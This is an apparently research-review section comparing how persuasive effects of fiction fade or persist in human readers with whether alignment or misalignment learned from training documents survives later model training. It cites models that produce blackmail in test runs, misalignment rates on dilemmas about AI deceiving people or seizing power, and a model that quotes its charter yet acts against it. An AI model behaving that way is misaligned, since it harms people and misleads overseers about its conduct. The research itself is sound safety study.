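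Researchers would need about 900 independent test cases per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 15%. They would also need to train several models on each type of document, because two training runs on the same text can produce different behaviour. Baines and colleagues used a single run for most of their results because repeating the midtraining would have cost too much. Comparing stories with reports would be similarly expensive, and the research on people suggests that the effect may be small.

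## Whether the effects last: delayed change in readers, later training in models

Researchers measured most of the effects above soon after people or models had taken in the text. But a health agency wants people to attend screening months later, and a developer wants a good disposition to last through the rest of a model's training.

### Two predictions about readers

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that a story's influence will fade. On that theory, a new belief lasts if people have thought about the arguments for it, because thinking gives them other beliefs that support it. Someone following a plot has little reason to examine a character's remark about toothbrushes, so any change in belief should have little support.

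Transportation theory predicts that a story's influence on readers will hold steady or even grow over time. Absorbed readers remember a story somewhat as they remember events they have witnessed, including places and feelings, and such memories should last. These readers also pay little attention to where each piece of information came from.

That inattention could produce a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive as people forget why they doubted it. They might have doubted a leaflet praising a drug because the drug's maker wrote it, or a novel because its author made things up.

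effect = pull of the message − discount for its source

Suppose a message would raise agreement by 0.8 points on a rating scale, but its doubtful source reduces that by 0.5, leaving 0.3. If the message's effect halves every eight weeks and the source's effect halves every week, the net effect rises to about 0.55 after two weeks (0.67 − 0.12) and falls to 0.20 after sixteen. The same message can therefore seem to grow more or less persuasive, depending on when researchers test it.

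### False facts after two weeks

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested these predictions with 81 people in Cologne. Of these, 58 read a German version of the kidnapping story that Gerrig and Prentice had used, with a love story added to make it more literary. Its characters mention 16 supposed facts in passing. Half are false, such as the claim that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. The other 23 people read an unrelated story. About half the participants rated statements on these subjects immediately after reading, and the rest about two weeks later.

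The table shows how much readers' agreement with the truth, measured on a 9-point scale, differed from that of the people who read the unrelated story.

| Statement in the story | Tested immediately | Tested after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| False | −0.34 | −0.61 |
| True | 0.00 | +0.15 |

The gap between the two rows grew from 0.34 to 0.76, a statistically reliable increase, but part of this came from the true statements. The effect of the false ones grew by 0.27, with a standard error of roughly 0.18, so that increase could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that the false beliefs lasted than that they grew stronger. People who enjoy thinking were no less affected by the false statements than others, which also fits transportation theory better than its rival.

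Appel and Richter did not check whether readers had forgotten the source. They suggest reminding people of it just before the delayed test, which should remove a sleeper effect. They also had no comparison group that read the same false statements in an essay, so the experiment can't show that beliefs from fiction last longer than beliefs from other texts.

### Stories and other messages after a delay

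Oschatz and Marker compared stories with non-narrative messages, mostly about health, across 14 experiments that tested people again after 1 to 180 days (62 days on average). At the delayed test, stories had an average advantage of 0.16 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.26), compared with 0.14 immediately. The delayed advantage was 0.19 for attitudes, 0.13 for intentions and 0.15 for behaviour. For beliefs it was 0.11, but the interval ran from −0.11 to 0.34.

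The immediate and delayed advantages did not differ reliably, which supports neither prediction. Oschatz and Marker conclude that both kinds of message fade together as newer messages displace them. Their data can't confirm this, because the gap would also hold steady if neither kind faded, and it would halve if both lost half their effect.

The advantage may also be less stable than the averages suggest. It was 0.002 smaller for each additional day of delay before the test. Oschatz and Marker describe this slope as close to zero, but over 62 days it adds up to 0.12, which is most of the advantage.

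There is also little sign of a sleeper effect specific to fiction. In the seven experiments with fictional stories, the advantage was 0.07 immediately and 0.08 after the delay. Absorption explained very little of the immediate advantage and did not reliably explain the delayed one.

### What takes the place of time in a model

A model's weights don't change between uses, so a finished model that produces blackmail in a fifth of test runs today will do so at about the same rate next year unless someone trains it again. Whether an effect lasts in a model therefore depends on whether it survives further training.

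Later training in a model is a little like one explanation of forgetting in people, that newer messages displace older ones. But developers choose much of that training to change how the model behaves, while no one gave Appel and Richter's readers lessons about exercise during the two-week delay.

### What survived post-training

The models in *Alignment Pretraining* all had the same post-training, first on about 4 billion tokens of example conversations and then on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives misalignment rates on the article dilemmas. In the last column, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

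| Added documents about AI | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Aligned AI, throughout training | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Aligned AI, after midtraining | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout training | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
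| Misaligned AI, after midtraining | 74% | 46% | 43% |

The good documents had a lasting effect. With the prompt, the model that had received them throughout training misbehaved in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the model without added documents.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, a model that received documents showing bad behaviour throughout training ended up better behaved than one that received none. The paper suggests that early exposure may make such behaviour easier to correct in post-training. When the researchers added these documents only late in training, the harm shrank but did not disappear.

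Before post-training, documents shown late in training had the largest effects, even though the models that received them then saw only about a tenth as many. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) also warns that documents may have more influence when a model learns them last. A test right after document training could therefore exaggerate their eventual effect. The rise from 1% to 15% for the good documents shown latest in training is consistent with this concern.

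This post-training was also a fairly weak test, because its safety examples mostly dealt with toxic content and dangerous requests, while the dilemmas were about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Most of the documents' effects on questionnaires about personality traits such as narcissism did disappear. Misalignment rates stayed about the same when the researchers trained the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. They trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

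Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effects of training on constitution documents last through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They started from four versions of a small Claude model. One had only ordinary chat and task training, and the other three had trained on the documents first. The advantage from the documents remained after reinforcement learning, and the researchers report that document training and reinforcement learning strengthened each other. But they chose reinforcement learning tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, so both stages pushed the model in the same direction.

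### When later training points the other way

Baines and colleagues tried later training that contradicted the documents. Their AI clerks had learned from 190 million tokens of documents to follow a charter or to choose the cheapest crew. These motives persisted through about 100 million tokens of general chat training and then determined how the clerks interpreted ambiguous examples. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous examples (2%) with examples that favoured the opposite motive.

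| Documents | Choices that fit the documents, all examples ambiguous | With 2% contrary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The charter documents explained the rules and their purpose. According to the elaboration likelihood model, attitudes based on reasons should resist later pressure, but these explanations gave little protection. The test didn't compare these documents with versions that left the explanations out, so it doesn't show that the explanations were useless.

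The contrary examples partly erased the charter's effect by making the clerk more sensitive to price, so it followed the charter less often as the approved crew became more expensive. In conversation, its answers still described the rules correctly and put them ahead of profit about as often as before.

Reinforcement learning weakened the charter's influence even without contrary examples. Baines and colleagues rewarded another model, Gemma 4 26B, for correct assignments in ambiguous cases. When the model answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised charter-following by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 when it learned from example answers. A version that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

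The researchers also invented a programming language, "Python 4", in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". The documents taught eight such rules, and later examples demonstrated four of them. As training on the examples continued, the models followed the other four rules less often. A model could stop using a rule even when no example contradicted it.

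Baines and colleagues also review other results, which are mixed. *Model Spec Midtraining* reported success, but OpenAI's researchers found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when they trained models to reason. In *Constitutional Midtraining*, Cho and colleagues found benefits in several settings, but the benefits were weaker when a model had to resist pressure. O'Brien and colleagues found that documents could influence later learning from both examples and rewards, but that the result depended on the training settings.

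These experiments suggest that what a model learns from documents can persist through a lot of unrelated or supportive training, but that a few examples that contradict it may undo it. The most severe failures come from an artificial task, usually with a single training run per condition, so they don't show how easily a commercial model's values would change.

### Fiction and expository text have not had the same test

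None of these studies compares how well the effects of fiction and expository text survive later training. *Alignment Pretraining* reports its fiction results only for models before post-training. Baines and colleagues used memos, blog posts and similar documents. Kutasov and colleagues say in their introduction that the benefits of both constitution documents and stories persisted through reinforcement learning, but the experiment they describe does not include a model trained on stories alone.

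In the researchers' smaller experiment with stories, the benefit survived the ordinary chat training that came before the tests, which is a little evidence that the effect lasts. They did not put a model trained on the same amount of expository text through the same steps.

The human findings predict that any advantage stories have in changing dispositions will stay about the same size over time. This prediction is hard to apply to language models because two months of a person's ordinary life has no obvious equivalent in tokens of post-training. A developer could make the advantage appear stable or fragile by choosing different examples for later training.

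### Losing the source and keeping the claim

For a model to show a sleeper effect, it would first have to give a claim less weight because of its source. Later training would then have to weaken the effect of the source faster than it weakens the claim. The claim must also gain influence, so forgetting the source is not enough.

Ordinary document training often fails to meet the first condition. Mayne and colleagues' models believed in Ed Sheeran's Olympic win despite the notices. A sleeper effect ends the same way, with the claim believed and the warning gone, but these models had no initial period of doubt. Models can learn to discount information in other ways, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed with their tags for reliable and unreliable definitions.

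Mayne and colleagues report a closer parallel. A model could confine the claimed win to documents with a notice, but it did not keep the claim confined under further training. If that training repeated the claim, though, the model was more like a reader rereading a story than one forgetting where the story came from.

Ahdritz and Kleiman's models showed a similar effect within a single answer, giving warnings about fan fiction and then no longer applying them. The label was still in the prompt, so the models still had access to the source information but had stopped using it.

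So a model can keep a claim without its source, but these experiments do not show that unrelated training makes it stop discounting a claim and rely on it more. Researchers could test this by training a model on claims marked with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' unreliable tag, then on text that mentions neither the tag nor the claims. If there is a sleeper effect, the model should rely on those claims more after the second round of training than before it.

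The clerks in Baines and colleagues' experiment could still recite the charter after it had lost most of its influence on their choices. This is nearly the opposite of a sleeper effect, in which a person is influenced by a message whose source they have forgotten.
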